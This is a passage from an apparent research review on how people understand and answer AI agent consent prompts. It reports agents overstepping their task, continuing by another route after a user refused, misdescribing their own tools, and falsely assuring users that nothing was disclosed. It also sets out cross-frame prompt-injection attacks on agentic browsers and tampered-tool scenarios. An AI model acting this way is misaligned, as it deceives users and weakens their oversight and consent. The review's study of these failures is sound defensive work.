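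Experience didn't help either. Of the 41 people who had owned an Alexa device for at least a year and used it several times a day, 56.1% thought only Amazon would learn Benji's name. The group is small, but hearing one voice every day would plausibly strengthen the impression of dealing with one company.

The five older adults in *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* also treated Alexa as a single entity. When one of them couldn't get the song she wanted, she blamed Alexa, although the limit came from Spotify's free service. They knew Amazon as a shop or a delivery firm. Three of the five thought it inappropriate for Amazon's staff or contractors to receive the times they used Alexa, but Amazon logs the time of every use. Five people are too few to show how widespread this is, but their responses do show that a prompt could name the right company and still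 mislead someone who has the wrong idea of what the company does.

### Custom GPTs and connected chatbot apps

Chatbots now have outside apps, such as custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that subscribers could build for particular tasks and offer in OpenAI's store. In *Privacy Perceptions of Custom GPTs by Users and Creators*, Ma, Maidhof and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who used custom GPTs, many of whom had also built some, and compared the interviewees' beliefs with OpenAI's documentation.

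With a basic GPT, the data stays on OpenAI's systems and the creator can't read the conversations. Thirteen participants correctly thought that only OpenAI collected their data, but seven thought the creator did too. One of the seven had used a GPT to write her CV and assumed that its creator had received her city, education and work history. Several people who had built GPTs knew from experience that they couldn't see this kind of information.

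Other GPTs had "actions", which could send information from a conversation to outside services after the user gave permission. Twelve participants realised that third parties were collecting data, but most weren't sure what was collected. One thought that a research GPT passed on only an article's title and summary, while others thought third parties might get everything, even login details. OpenAI did not verify the outside services' privacy or security practices. One experienced creator described the store as "like a screen" that makes people more comfortable trusting what is behind it. Balash's participants treated Google's name in a similar way.

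Even a careful user would have had trouble finding out more. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) found that most of the actions in GPTs came from third parties, and that 3.5% of GPTs with actions included one particular advertising service. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* examined 5,286 GPTs and the fields of data they could send to outside services. About 35% of the fields allowed sensitive or identifying information to be shared, but only 15% of the corresponding privacy policies disclosed the data flows completely. The interviews in Ma and colleagues' study suggest one reason. One creator had copied a standard policy from a plug-in, and another had asked ChatGPT to write his.

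OpenAI is replacing custom GPTs with plugins, which can include connected apps. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for custom GPTs. Plugins can still involve other companies. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, a connected app may receive relevant parts of the conversation, relevant memories ChatGPT has kept about the user, and the user's approximate location. The app's provider then handles this information under its own terms.

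OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks the design app Canva for a flyer for her business. The app may use ChatGPT's memory that she walks dogs for a living. She named Canva, so she knows which company is involved, unlike many of the people who listened to Alexa. But she didn't mention dog walking in her request, and she may not realise that Canva could learn about it.

The interviews with users of Microsoft's assistant Copilot in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) suggest that many people don't care much which company gets their data. Participants were largely unconcerned, whether or not they believed their data stayed within Microsoft, and advertising was the only use that drew much disapproval. The users whose comments appear in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) were far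 more suspicious. One asked exactly which third parties received data from OpenAI, and another worried about OpenAI passing "juicy data" to Microsoft. People who write about privacy unprompted are probably more worried than most, which may explain some of the difference. The Copilot interviews also suggest that people care what the recipient wants the data for, which a prompt naming only the recipient would leave out.

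### Whether Seatchange acts for Petrel Air

Dana has less information than the people who judged pairs of websites. They could open both sites and read the footers, but her prompt shows only one name, which looks nothing like the airline's. If she judges by the name alone, she may refuse Seatchange even if it really is the contractor.

If she opens the page instead, she may find Petrel Air's logo and a line at the bottom reading "Official rebooking partner of Petrel Air". These provide almost no evidence of a connection to Petrel Air, because Seatchange, or someone pretending to be Seatchange, put them there. Most people would still find them reassuring.

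Better evidence would have to come from the airline. Dana could go to petrelair.example, using the address from her original booking and not the one in the new email, and check whether the airline's rebooking page links to seatchange.example. Google applied the same idea when it required a file on every site in a set. Few people would make this check for a flight change, but software could make it in seconds and put the result in the prompt: "Petrel Air's rebooking page links to this site", or "We found no link to this site from Petrel Air".

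The check would have to ignore pages where customers can post, or a fraudster could plant the link in a review. A missing link wouldn't prove fraud, since many companies never mention their contractors. If the link is there, Dana can be fairly confident that the airline sends its customers to Seatchange. Seatchange is still a separate company, with its own terms for handling a passport number, and she doesn't know what the agent is about to give it.

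## What people think their agent can see, remember and do

Dana can't tell what the agent is about to give Seatchange, partly because she doesn't know what information the agent has. She may have forgotten that the old visa application was still in her mailbox, and when the prompt appears, she could easily think the agent has read only one email from an airline.

### What an agent can see

A consumer agent may have access to much more than a mailbox from the start. OpenAI offers personal agents called Dots, which keep working on a project between conversations. On 2 December 2026, it opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, as Bonifacic reported in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, each Dot has its own computer, can use the apps that its user connects, and starts with context from ChatGPT's memory of the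 user. The user chooses what the Dot may do alone and can pause it at any time. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists travel arrangements among the jobs that OpenAI says a Dot can handle, so Dana's errand is typical.

Connecting an account can take a deliberate step. Voorhees explains in *OpenAI Adds iCloud Calendar and Mail Plugins and Dot Texting* that ChatGPT's plugins for Apple's iCloud mail and calendar require an app-specific password, which is a separate password for one outside program. Someone who has just created that password knows that ChatGPT can get into her mail. She may be less aware of what ChatGPT remembers about her, since that can come from chats she had months ago for other reasons.

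An agent can also see more of a web page than the person looking at it. Some agents read the page's code, and *PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this code can contain personal information that the page doesn't display. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that agents in some browsers could read text masked on screen, such as a password shown as a row of dots.

The main tests, in January and February 2026, used pages that embed content from another site in a frame. In an ordinary browser, the same-origin policy keeps the page and the frame apart, whatever text they contain. An agent, like the user, operates outside both sites. In several of the browsers tested, it could read the page and the frame together and fill in forms.

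Once an agent has read the frame, the same-origin policy doesn't stop it from copying the contents into a form on the surrounding page. Whether it does so depends on what the language model chooses to do next, and the model chooses after reading whatever an attacker has written on the page. A successful prompt injection therefore breaks the separation between the sites. The victim only has to visit a malicious page and ask the agent to summarise it.

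For the attack to work, the sensitive site must allow other sites to embed it, and its cookies must still work inside the frame. The attack can also run the other way, with a malicious advert stealing from the page around it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave every company more than 60 days' notice before publishing.

| Browser and agent | What the tests found | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, in Agent Mode | Full attack demonstrated | Declined the report |
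| Chrome with Gemini | Attack possible if an injection succeeds | Acknowledged it |
| Claude for Chrome | Attack possible if an injection succeeds | No reply by publication |
| Perplexity Comet | Attack possible if an injection succeeds | None listed |
| Brave Leo | More limited agent, stronger security | Acknowledged it |
| Edge with Copilot | More limited agent, stronger security | Acknowledged it |
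| Firefox, using Claude | More limited agent, stronger security | Listed both as declining and as not replying |

OpenAI said it declined because the report lacked a complete prompt injection attack, although the published paper includes one against Atlas. The researchers also found that some browsers met the conditions for two related attacks. One takes actions on another site in the user's name, and the other plants false material in the agent's chat memory.

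These results describe versions from early 2026, and the companies may have changed their products since. The trade-off between safety and usefulness is likely to last longer. The most restrictive browsers give the agent limited information about a page in a fixed format, which makes it safer but less useful, while the least restrictive let it use the browser much as a person would. In a University of Washington account, Kohlbrenner described the attacks on agents as, to some extent, "the same attacks you would do against a human, but tailored for machines". He added that agents still fall for some attacks that people wouldn't.

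Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested existing agentic browsers in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* and found that the browsers frequently moved data between sites in ways the same-origin policy is meant to prevent, even when nobody was attacking them.

### What people think it can see

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 15 people in China, 14 of them men, who already used agents such as Manus and Operator. The interviews informed the design of PrivWeb, an add-on that hides personal details from web agents. Many interviewees had no clear idea what their agents collected or passed on, and they often suspected the worst. "It feels like it can crawl all information," one said of the browser. Others guessed that companies used their data for training or kept it on cloud servers, but had no evidence either way.

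Some users believed that an agent could collect their employer's internal files from their laptops. The researchers count this as a mistake, and it probably is for an agent confined to a browser. But the belief would be correct for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can read and write files there. Someone who learns what one agent can access may therefore be wrong about the next one, even though both take typed requests and reply in much the same way.

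A few interviewees took precautions that didn't require them to know exactly what an agent could see, remember or do. One cleared his browsing history and sessions so that an agent would find little there. Another normally used agents only on a home computer, away from other work. Dana could similarly give an agent a mailbox that contains only her travel bookings, but she'd have to set it up in advance, and the agent would then have to ask her for the passport number.

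People who work with agents professionally are more confident. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 73.0% of 115 software practitioners said they fully understood how their agents behaved. But 62.6% doubted that agents were doing what they claimed, so at least a third must have said both.

The two answers conflict less than they seem to, because these practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could see. They can inspect a changed line of code without knowing which other files the agent read, and one interviewee said it was impossible to see what an agent's sub-agents were doing. Another said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to".

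### What stays with the agent on the next site

A browser stores each site's cookies separately, but an agent usually keeps what it has read in one place, its context. This is the text and images that the language model receives each time it works out the next step. The context typically includes the user's request, the pages the agent has visited and its earlier actions. When Dana's agent moves from her mail to seatchange.example, the visa application is still in its context.

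The agent has to keep some of what it read in the mailbox to fill in the form, but its context doesn't confine each fact to the site it came from. The context can also last through several tasks in one session, so something the agent read for one task is still there during the next.

In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents give such facts away on sites that don't ask for them and contain no malicious instructions. In one scenario, the user first tells the agent not to tell any website about their other accounts or personal details. The user then asks it to look up their role in a trade union's members list, and later to register them for a community event. The event's site offers registration through several organisations, including the union, or "Continue without an organization". All the options work equally well.

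Agents that had read about the union membership chose the union's option in 90.3% of sessions, and the site's log recorded the choice. The agents never typed the words "union member", and the same-origin policy worked as intended throughout.

The researchers ran 9,760 sessions with six language models and 20 kinds of private fact, such as a user's occupation or bank. Agents carrying a private fact revealed it through their choices in 61.1% of sessions. When agents had written themselves a note that the fact must not be shared, they still revealed it in 56.7% of sessions. Agents were more likely to reveal a fact if they had used it in the earlier task.

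The rate on ordinary websites is probably lower, because the researchers designed every second site to include an option that matched the secret. The agent's failure to follow instructions is more worrying than the rate. The user had stated a clear rule in advance, which is about as much as a careful person could do, and most people would probably expect it to work. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent's final message also falsely assured the user that it had disclosed nothing.

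### How often people notice a problem

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people notice when an agent misleads them or mishandles their information. The researchers built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab, where people do realistic tasks with an agent set up to go wrong. Each of the 303 participants did three of the nine tasks, such as choosing between job candidates or answering email.

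One of the jobs is uncomfortably similar to Dana's. The agent booked a health appointment and then a flight, and it entered the user's recent heart surgery under the flight's "special requirements" without being asked.

The researchers designed the nine scenarios around three things that they think users take for granted:

- **Perception:** the agent is working from genuine information that nobody has tampered with. Five scenarios broke this assumption, including one in which hidden text in a CV changed the agent's ranking of the candidates.
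- **Memory:** the agent keeps track of what it knows and doesn't mix up separate tasks. Three scenarios broke this one, including the flight booking.
- **Action:** the agent's tools do what they are supposed to do. In the one scenario here, a tampered tool made the agent overstate the price of a rival taxi service.

The list came from published research on attacks, so it describes where agents are weak. Li and colleagues didn't ask people whether they held these assumptions, though people probably couldn't delegate much without them.

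After the jobs, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. In the group that had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", which the researchers counted as perceiving an attack. Only 2.7% could also correctly describe what had gone wrong. Someone who thought a cover letter read strangely but couldn't say why would count only towards the first figure.

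Before they started, 75.3% of participants said they were confident they could spot problems with AI systems. Comparing that figure with how many noticed something is a little unfair, because the question was about errors and unexpected behaviour in general, and some of the attacks left little to find. In the email scenario, the agent sent personal information to an attacker and then deleted the evidence. But the more confident participants were no more likely to notice something than the less confident (about 8.0% compared with 8.9%).

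The exact percentages are uncertain because the paper reports two different sets of group sizes. One table also lists 85 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, probably counting anyone who noticed something in at least one of their three jobs. By any of these counts, most people did not notice the attack.

Warnings helped somewhat. A reminder beside each agent answer raised the share of people who noticed something to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious raised it to 25.0%. The alert worked best where people could easily check the answer. In a web search task, the share rose from 9.8% to 50%, but in the email task it rose only from 9.3% to 15%.

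People who saw the warnings and still missed the attack often trusted agents more afterwards. One participant said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". If Dana reacts the same way, she may take the prompt about seatchange.example as a sign that someone has thought about her security, and worry less about the passport number.

### Whether expertise helps

Li and colleagues report that experts did worse than other people, which they call the "Expert's Paradox". Among participants who saw only the disclaimer, 6.8% of those with advanced IT or coding experience noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the rest. In a task where the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the experts noticed, while 8.1% of the others did. The researchers think experts focus on the quality of an agent's work and take for granted how the agent produced it.

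This explanation is plausible, but the gap may not be real. It is less than three percentage points in the main group, and the researchers report no significance test for it, though it runs in the same direction in all three warning groups. In a related comparison, 4.6% of people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something, compared with 10.7% of people with less education, a statistically significant difference. But having a doctorate doesn't make someone an expert in the task at hand, and the study's experts all came from IT, so it doesn't show how a doctor would do with a medical agent. The safer conclusion is that technical expertise didn't protect people.

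Suspicion may do more to help people notice attacks. Those who noticed one had reported less trust in AI systems beforehand, and more of them had already seen an AI system go wrong.

The researchers also asked participants what protections they would like. Warnings about risky output were the most popular choice, at 61.1%. Keeping permissions and data separate between apps was the least popular of the five listed options, at 31.7%, although it would have kept information about the heart surgery out of the flight booking. Perhaps people don't ask for separation because they already assume it, or because they have never pictured information moving between apps inside an agent. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

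### Where people felt the agent had gone too far

People may not foresee what an agent will do, but they often have firm views once they find out. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science undergraduates to do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, using invented documents and a test email account. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used a similar agent.

In one task, 20 students had OpenClaw draft and send an email to a professor, and it sent the email without showing it to them first. All 20 named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task, even though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still believed it should have stopped for a review in case there was something to add or leave out.

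The students' instructions had authorised the agent to send, but the students had expected it to pause first. Pochampally and colleagues call it "delegation regret" when an agent does its job competently but the user regrets that it acted without asking.

The students strongly wanted the agent to ask first only for the email, where that preference averaged 4.65 on a scale from 1 to 5. It averaged between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks. The lowest score was for the task with the most at stake, finding the right version of a graded assignment to submit. In that task, the agent only gave an answer, which the students could check before acting on it.

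The researchers suggest that the email mattered because it reached another person and couldn't be taken back. They add that the tasks differed in other ways too, so the study can't isolate the cause. If they are right, people should want an agent to ask before it sends a passport number to a booking site, because that has both features.

Other surprises were smaller. Eight students hadn't expected OpenClaw to save a schedule as a new file on the computer, and several were uneasy that it had read unrelated financial documents while looking for a tuition deadline. The students might never have known about either action if the study's screen hadn't shown the agent's file operations as they happened.

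The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* had similar experiences with real work. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Its permissions allowed this, though the practitioner had meant to allow changes only to that project. Another practitioner refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued in a different way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A person who clicks "Deny" may mean to forbid an action entirely, while the software blocks only one way of doing it.

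Many practitioners would also refuse the access that a personal assistant needs for errands like Dana's. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, even though they use agents regularly. They were mostly thinking of coding tools, which seldom need a mailbox, so they might be more flexible about an agent that handles travel.

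### The failures that people don't see

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) looked for complaints of this kind on a much larger scale. The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to pick out 6,623 descriptions of agents not behaving as their users expected. About 16% concerned the limits of the agent's authority, most often work outside the task (7.5%) or a serious step taken without asking (4.2%). Complaints about agents that asked too often were much rarer, at 1.2%.

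Most of the posts came from communities focused on coding or on running language models, and people are more likely to post about a dramatic failure than a dull one. The percentages therefore describe what people complain about, not how often each problem happens. When the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, they found no correlation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and the share of respondents who had experienced it.

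The survey's main finding was that people expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. Respondents rated bypassing a security control and exposing private information among the most serious. Only one of the 14 people asked about exposed information had experienced it, the lowest figure for any of the 23 kinds of failure. Some of the other 13 may have had information exposed without noticing, because agents in the *AgentTell* experiments often exposed it through choices that a user would have little reason to question.

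Asking an agent what it can do is unreliable. In about 3% of the failures reported on Reddit, the agent misdescribed its own tools or abilities. One user's agent said it couldn't email anyone, although it was connected to Gmail. A user who believed it would have underestimated what the agent could do.

A record made by the surrounding software would be better evidence. Among practitioners, 57.9% asked for lasting logs of what the agent had done, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what it had accessed. Dana's record might say "Opened: visa application, 2023. About to send: passport number, home address, employer." If she read it before pressing "Allow", she would learn that the agent had opened more than the one email she thought it had read.

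## What people understand and notice in consent prompts

A line like that would help only if Dana read and understood it. If she presses "Allow" without looking, better wording makes no difference. Even if she reads the prompt carefully, she might take "continue on seatchange.example" to mean only looking at the page, when it also covers filling in the form. A fuller explanation could prevent that misunderstanding, but it would also take longer to read, so she might be more likely to skip it.

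### Android's permission page

Early Android phones let researchers measure both whether people notice consent prompts and whether they understand them. In 2011, anyone installing an app from Google's store reached a final page that listed the app's permissions, such as reading text messages or using the internet. They could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions.

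In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users recruited through adverts inside apps. They also watched 25 other people use their own phones in a coffee shop. These participants thought the study was about how people choose apps. The researchers asked them to install a shopping coupon app, then asked what had been on the page they had just passed.

The researchers excluded one participant who had never installed an app without help. Of the other 24, four (17%) had looked at the permissions, ten hadn't looked this time but knew the list existed, and ten didn't know about it. In the survey, a similar share, 17.5%, said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

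Three of the ten participants who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. Another participant had once worried about apps that requested her location, but so many did that she gradually stopped worrying.

The survey showed each person three permissions from a pool of 11 and asked what each one allowed. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. Only 8 of 302 people got all three right, and the average score was 21%. More than half of the answers (53%) included at least one correct option, so people often knew roughly what a permission was about but misjudged how much it allowed.

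The page's design caused some of these mistakes by grouping permissions under large headings and putting the details in small type. The permission to make phone calls came under "Services that cost you money", and 31.8% of the people asked about it thought it let an app charge their credit card. Only 35.3% knew that it let the app place calls.

Knowing the app didn't help much. In the coffee shop, people correctly explained, on average, 39% of the permissions of an app they had recently used. When asked whether that app could send text messages without the owner's knowledge, only nine of the 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. Most of the mistakes came from people whose app had no such permission. They reasoned that "phone calls" or "network communication" probably covered texting, and one of them had written some Android software. To be sure that an app can't do something, a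 person has to know that a separate permission for it exists.

Similarly, Dana's prompt doesn't specify whether the agent must ask again before uploading a document. If she assumes it must, she'll approve the prompt more readily.

People may also refuse permissions they don't understand. Five of the 25 participants could describe rejecting an app because of its permissions, but one of those five couldn't explain any permission correctly and another explained only two out of seven. Only five participants both paid attention to permissions at least some of the time and explained them reasonably well. Felt and colleagues suggest that such a minority might be enough, because they could warn everyone else in the app's reviews, which most participants read. That wouldn't work for Dana, because her prompt concerns her own mailbox and flight, so there are no reviews of it for her to read.

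### Do people ignore nine warnings in ten?

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested a claim often repeated in computer security, that users click through more than 90% of certificate warnings. Browsers show these full-page messages when they can't verify that they have reached the right site. The study covered about 25.4 million warnings, mostly in May and June 2013, using data from Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share it. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through.

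| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be fraudulent | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

None of these figures is near 90%. Even for the kind of certificate error that Chrome users ignored most, the rate was 81.8%. (The Firefox certificate figure comes from a test version of the browser and only about 11,000 warnings, compared with 16.7 million for Chrome.)

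The higher numbers come from laboratories. In a 2009 experiment with 100 people that Akhawe and Felt describe, between 90% and 100% clicked through in two browsers, but only 55% to 60% in the third. When another team repeated the experiment, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In a third study, 53% of all participants continued to a bank's site after a warning, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

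Part of the difference between Firefox and Chrome came from how often each browser asked. Firefox remembered a site that the user accepted, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who leaves one faulty site and visits another nine times. She would accept 50% of warnings in Firefox (one of two) and 90% in Chrome (nine of ten), although she behaved identically. An agent's approval rate has the same weakness, because it rises if the software keeps asking about something the user has already accepted.

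People also heeded the more reliable warnings more often. Warnings about harmful or fraudulent sites were nearly always right, while certificate warnings were often false alarms caused by badly configured servers. The warnings differed in other ways, so reliability may not be why people heeded some more than others, though it would be a sensible reason.

These results are more encouraging for warnings than for consent prompts. A browser shows a malware warning only after finding the site on a list of dangerous sites, and the warning urges the visitor to leave. A prompt such as "Allow the agent to continue on seatchange.example?" is based on no such finding and doesn't advise the user how to answer.

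Two of the smaller findings do apply to agents. People clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of certificate warnings, and nobody opened Firefox's "Technical Details", so most users would miss the passport number if a prompt mentioned it only under "More information". Extra clicks also did little to deter people. Chrome users bypassed malware warnings more often than Firefox users, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision and then click as many times as necessary.

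### Habituation

Among people who clicked through a certificate warning in Chrome, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds. They clicked through warnings for the most common type of error fastest and most often. Akhawe and Felt took this as a sign of fatigue.

Psychologists call the underlying process habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring, which happens without a decision to stop caring. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues showed people security warnings while scanning their brains. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second exposure and fell further with each repetition. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) followed people over a five-day working week and found that the pattern held.

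A person may recognise a familiar warning at a glance, so less brain activity doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) therefore added a three-week field experiment that measured how people responded to permission warnings. People heeded the warnings substantially less over time.

All three studies also tested "polymorphic" warnings, which look different each time they appear. These held people's attention better, and in the field experiment people still heeded them at a high rate after three weeks. According to BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), slight changes in appearance led people to heed warnings 20 percent more of the time.

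*The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and a brain-scanning study, found that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings that resemble them, even when people can consciously tell the two apart. Making the warnings look or work differently from the notifications reduced the effect. On this evidence, a user's reaction to their first agent prompt may depend partly on how many other notifications they have dismissed that day.

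People scrutinise consent prompts less as they answer many similar ones. With agents, this is usually called approval fatigue. Habituation is probably one cause. Another is that people learn from experience that the prompts hardly ever matter, and reasonably stop reading them. Changing a prompt's colours may reduce habituation, but it doesn't give people a reason to think the next prompt will matter more than the last.

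### Prompts that show a command

Programmers have used agents more heavily than most people, and their agents ask permission to run commands on their computers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most consent prompts in real products show the raw command on a single line, the least informative format it identified.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. The way people reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, often as an alternative to answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information. (Some reports involved both.)

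If an agent asks to run "python3 setup.py", many programmers would recognise the command as a routine way to install something. But it runs whatever code is in setup.py, and the prompt doesn't show that code, so even careful reading of the prompt wouldn't reveal the danger. People who repeatedly gain nothing from reading prompts have little reason to keep reading them.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

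The largest experiment on people's attention to agent prompts comes from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a test with 1,053 professional testers. A research vendor recruited and paid them for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they answered permission prompts.

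Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The researchers also submitted the same commands to auto mode, where an AI classifier reviews actions in place of the user.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

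Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people blocked six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated from those numbers.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 of 1,053 (89.6%) instead of 937 (89.0%), so human review would have added 6 catches.

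People caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, where their help would have mattered most. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16. This suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise.

This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way if a classifier also checked commands. They might pay even less attention if they knew that software had already checked a command, or much closer attention if they saw a prompt only when the software was unsure. The experiment didn't test either arrangement.

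### Rare dangers and many prompts

The testers each faced one dangerous command in a single session. In ordinary work, dangerous commands may be weeks apart. Suppose a programmer answers 100 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented rate, since Anthropic doesn't give one). She would see a dangerous prompt about once every two working weeks.

If she catches 13.6% of them, she'll stop three or four and approve the other 21 or 22. If she catches only 5%, as the testers did late in their sessions, she'll stop about one.

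She could do better by reading every prompt for 30 seconds, but that would take about 208 hours a year, or more than five 40-hour weeks. Even if she caught all 25 dangerous commands, she would have spent more than eight hours on each one. That would be worthwhile if the worst of them would have deleted a company's database. But she doesn't know in advance which prompts are dangerous, and any given prompt has a one in 1,000 chance of being dangerous.

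Someone like Dana would see far fewer prompts. At four a day, she would answer 1,460 a year, and one or two would be dangerous if the rate of dangerous prompts were the same. She might press "Allow" several hundred times before seeing the first prompt she should refuse.

### How far to trust the experiment

The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, and a bad approval had no consequences for them. In the browser studies, people took more risks when they felt safe or were playing a role, so programmers reviewing commands in their own projects would probably catch more than 13.6%. But even if they caught three times as many, they would miss nearly six in ten.

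The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret. Anthropic doesn't say how many people were in each group, or whether it chose the moment for the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been fast workers who clicked quickly from the start. Still, the earlier research makes it likely that habituation contributed.

The results also show only how often the testers and the classifier caught dangerous commands. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands each blocked in this experiment. A full comparison needs both figures, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command and still be useless.

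Anthropic also had a stake in the result. It built the classifier and published the figures to explain why auto mode was becoming the default for most Claude Code subscribers. In October, it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on three kinds of subscription. The company says business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review), so fewer interruptions help its sales as well as its users.

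Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier article, was more cautious. It reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude tried to do something the user hadn't authorised, and it calls switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. The August experiment doesn't show whether that is still true, because it measured typical reviewers rather than careful ones.

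Anthropic's data from real use is consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user didn't explicitly request, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own settings, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

Willison (2026), who is outside Anthropic, agreed in his software blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to approve an action every few steps won't keep them safe. He pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode had stopped every prompt injection in a test.

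The 13.6% figure may not hold for other people or other kinds of prompt. The broader finding, that people approve most of the dangerous requests in a stream of routine ones, is easier to believe because Lain and colleagues, who had no commercial interest in the result, found something similar. Most of the fraudulent links in their study got past the confirmation page, even though people saw far fewer prompts.

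### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts (93% in its earlier article) but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself that people approve prompts by reflex. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks such a high rate suggests that many people are clicking by reflex. The experiment is much better evidence of this, because the researchers knew which answer was right.

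The contrast with plans shows that people who use agents are willing to say no. Several differences could explain why they reject plans so much more often than commands. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, so the programmer can compare it with what she wanted. She also sees fewer plans than commands, and she sees them before the work begins, when changing course takes little effort.

A higher rejection rate for plans than for individual commands doesn't show that people are good at finding dangers in plans. Someone may reject a plan because it is too complicated or she has thought of a better idea. Plans may also be wrong more often. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the rejected plans were harmful, or how many harmful ones people approved. Finding out would require repeating the experiment with a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

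A plan for Dana's errand might read, "Find the cancelled booking, open the airline's rebooking link, choose the earliest flight, complete the form." She might reject it because she hates early flights, which would be a real decision based on a preference she knows better than software does. The corrected plan would still send her passport number to Seatchange, but she couldn't tell that from "complete the form."

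### Checking without finding the fault

People can also look closely, understand much of what they see, and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that an automatic check caught in two others, and contained an error that the check missed in the remaining two. The researchers had told participants that passing the check didn't guarantee that the code was right.

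Participants fixed 28 of the 71 undetected errors for which the researchers had results. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the required check, but it was often the wrong thing, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to check its own work.

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the agent's error in 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

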